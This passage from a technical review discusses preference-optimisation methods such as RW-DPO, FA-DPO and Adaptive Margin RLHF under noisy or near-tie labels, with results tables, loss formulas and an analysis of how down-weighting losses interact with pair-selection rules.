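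| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed well despite flipped labels, but finding those labels can't fully explain why. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels.

**A noise scale for each prompt.** Khorasani and colleagues train with the loss

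−log σ((Δ̂ − m)/q),

where Δ̂ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, m is the strength margin and q is the prompt's fitted noise scale. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap reaches the margin. Their best version also corrects for response length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when q was fixed at 1. Fitting q required training five extra models. Since q depends only on the prompt, a near-tie and a clear pair for the same prompt get the same discount.

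### Tests with noise on close pairs

These results provide little evidence about excess noise on near-ties. FA-DPO had the most impressive figures in tests where label flips depended on the responses. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative. But Xu and colleagues had first removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which was 31% of the training data, and they removed close pairs from the test set too. The flip model could also learn which labels to reverse because the flips followed a fixed rule based on features of the responses, whereas random errors on near-ties follow no such rule.

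When the researchers added no label flips and kept the close pairs in the training data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked test pairs with an accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher than the best alternative. However, its responses won no more often than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF* includes a test in which flips become more likely as a comparison gets closer. The labels in question state which of two preferences is stronger, not which of two responses is better. Chittepu and colleagues kept the correct label with probability

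σ((m₁ − m₂)/T),

where m₁ and m₂ are the score gaps of the stronger and weaker preference, and T is a temperature that controls the noise. If the two gaps differ by 2, the label is correct 88% of the time at T = 1 and 53% at T = 16.

They tested two ways of pairing preferences. One paired them at random, and the other compared each with two weaker ones, which gives close pairs more influence.

| Pairing | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 16 | Win rate, T = 1 | Win rate, T = 16 |
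|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2% | 69.5% | 56% | 59% |
| Each with two weaker | 80.6% | 84.3% | 56% | 56% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to this noise and suggest that the flips act as a mild regulariser. The labels may instead have contributed little to these scores, since many were nearly random at T = 16. The test may also miss damage that had already occurred at its starting point, T = 1. With random pairing, the win rate there was 56%, compared with 62.4% in the main experiment, which added no noise. The direction of every original preference stayed correct, so the test doesn't show what happens when annotators choose the wrong response on a near-tie.

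In the main experiment, comparing each preference with two weaker ones instead of pairing preferences at random raised test accuracy from 71.1% to 80.0% but lowered the win rate from 62.4% to 57.8%. The accuracy gain came mostly from better predictions on weak preferences, those between close pairs. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

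### Matching the loss to the selection rule

A loss that down-weights near-ties can discard much of the information gathered by a selection rule that favours them. Suppose the rule selects so many near-ties that they supply 90% of the information about some weight in θ, and clear pairs supply the other 10%. If the loss multiplies the influence of near-tie labels by 0.1, the variance of the estimate triples, so a thousand labels give only as much precision as about 330 fully weighted ones. If the loss ignores near-ties altogether, they give as much as 100.

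This calculation assumes that the near-tie labels were as informative as the selection rule predicted. If they were close to random, discounting them in the loss was correct and collecting them was the mistake. Either way, selection and training should use the same noise model. If the loss uses a noise curve with a 50% flip rate at a tie, the selection score should use that curve too, which shifts the budget to pairs with larger gaps.

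Losses that give less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions carry another risk, because the model may be wrong. In the earlier example, a reward model that gave clarity half its true weight predicted a gap of −1.5 on a pair whose true gap was 3. About 95% of annotators would choose the better response, but the model gives that choice a probability of only 18%. Under the ordinary loss, each of these correct labels pulls with a force of 0.82. With the constant-flip loss and ε = 10%, the force falls to 0.49, a 40% reduction in the influence of labels that could correct the model.

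RW-DPO's guarantee assumes that the first fit already points in roughly the right direction, so choosing the first batch at random is safer than choosing it by uncertainty sampling.
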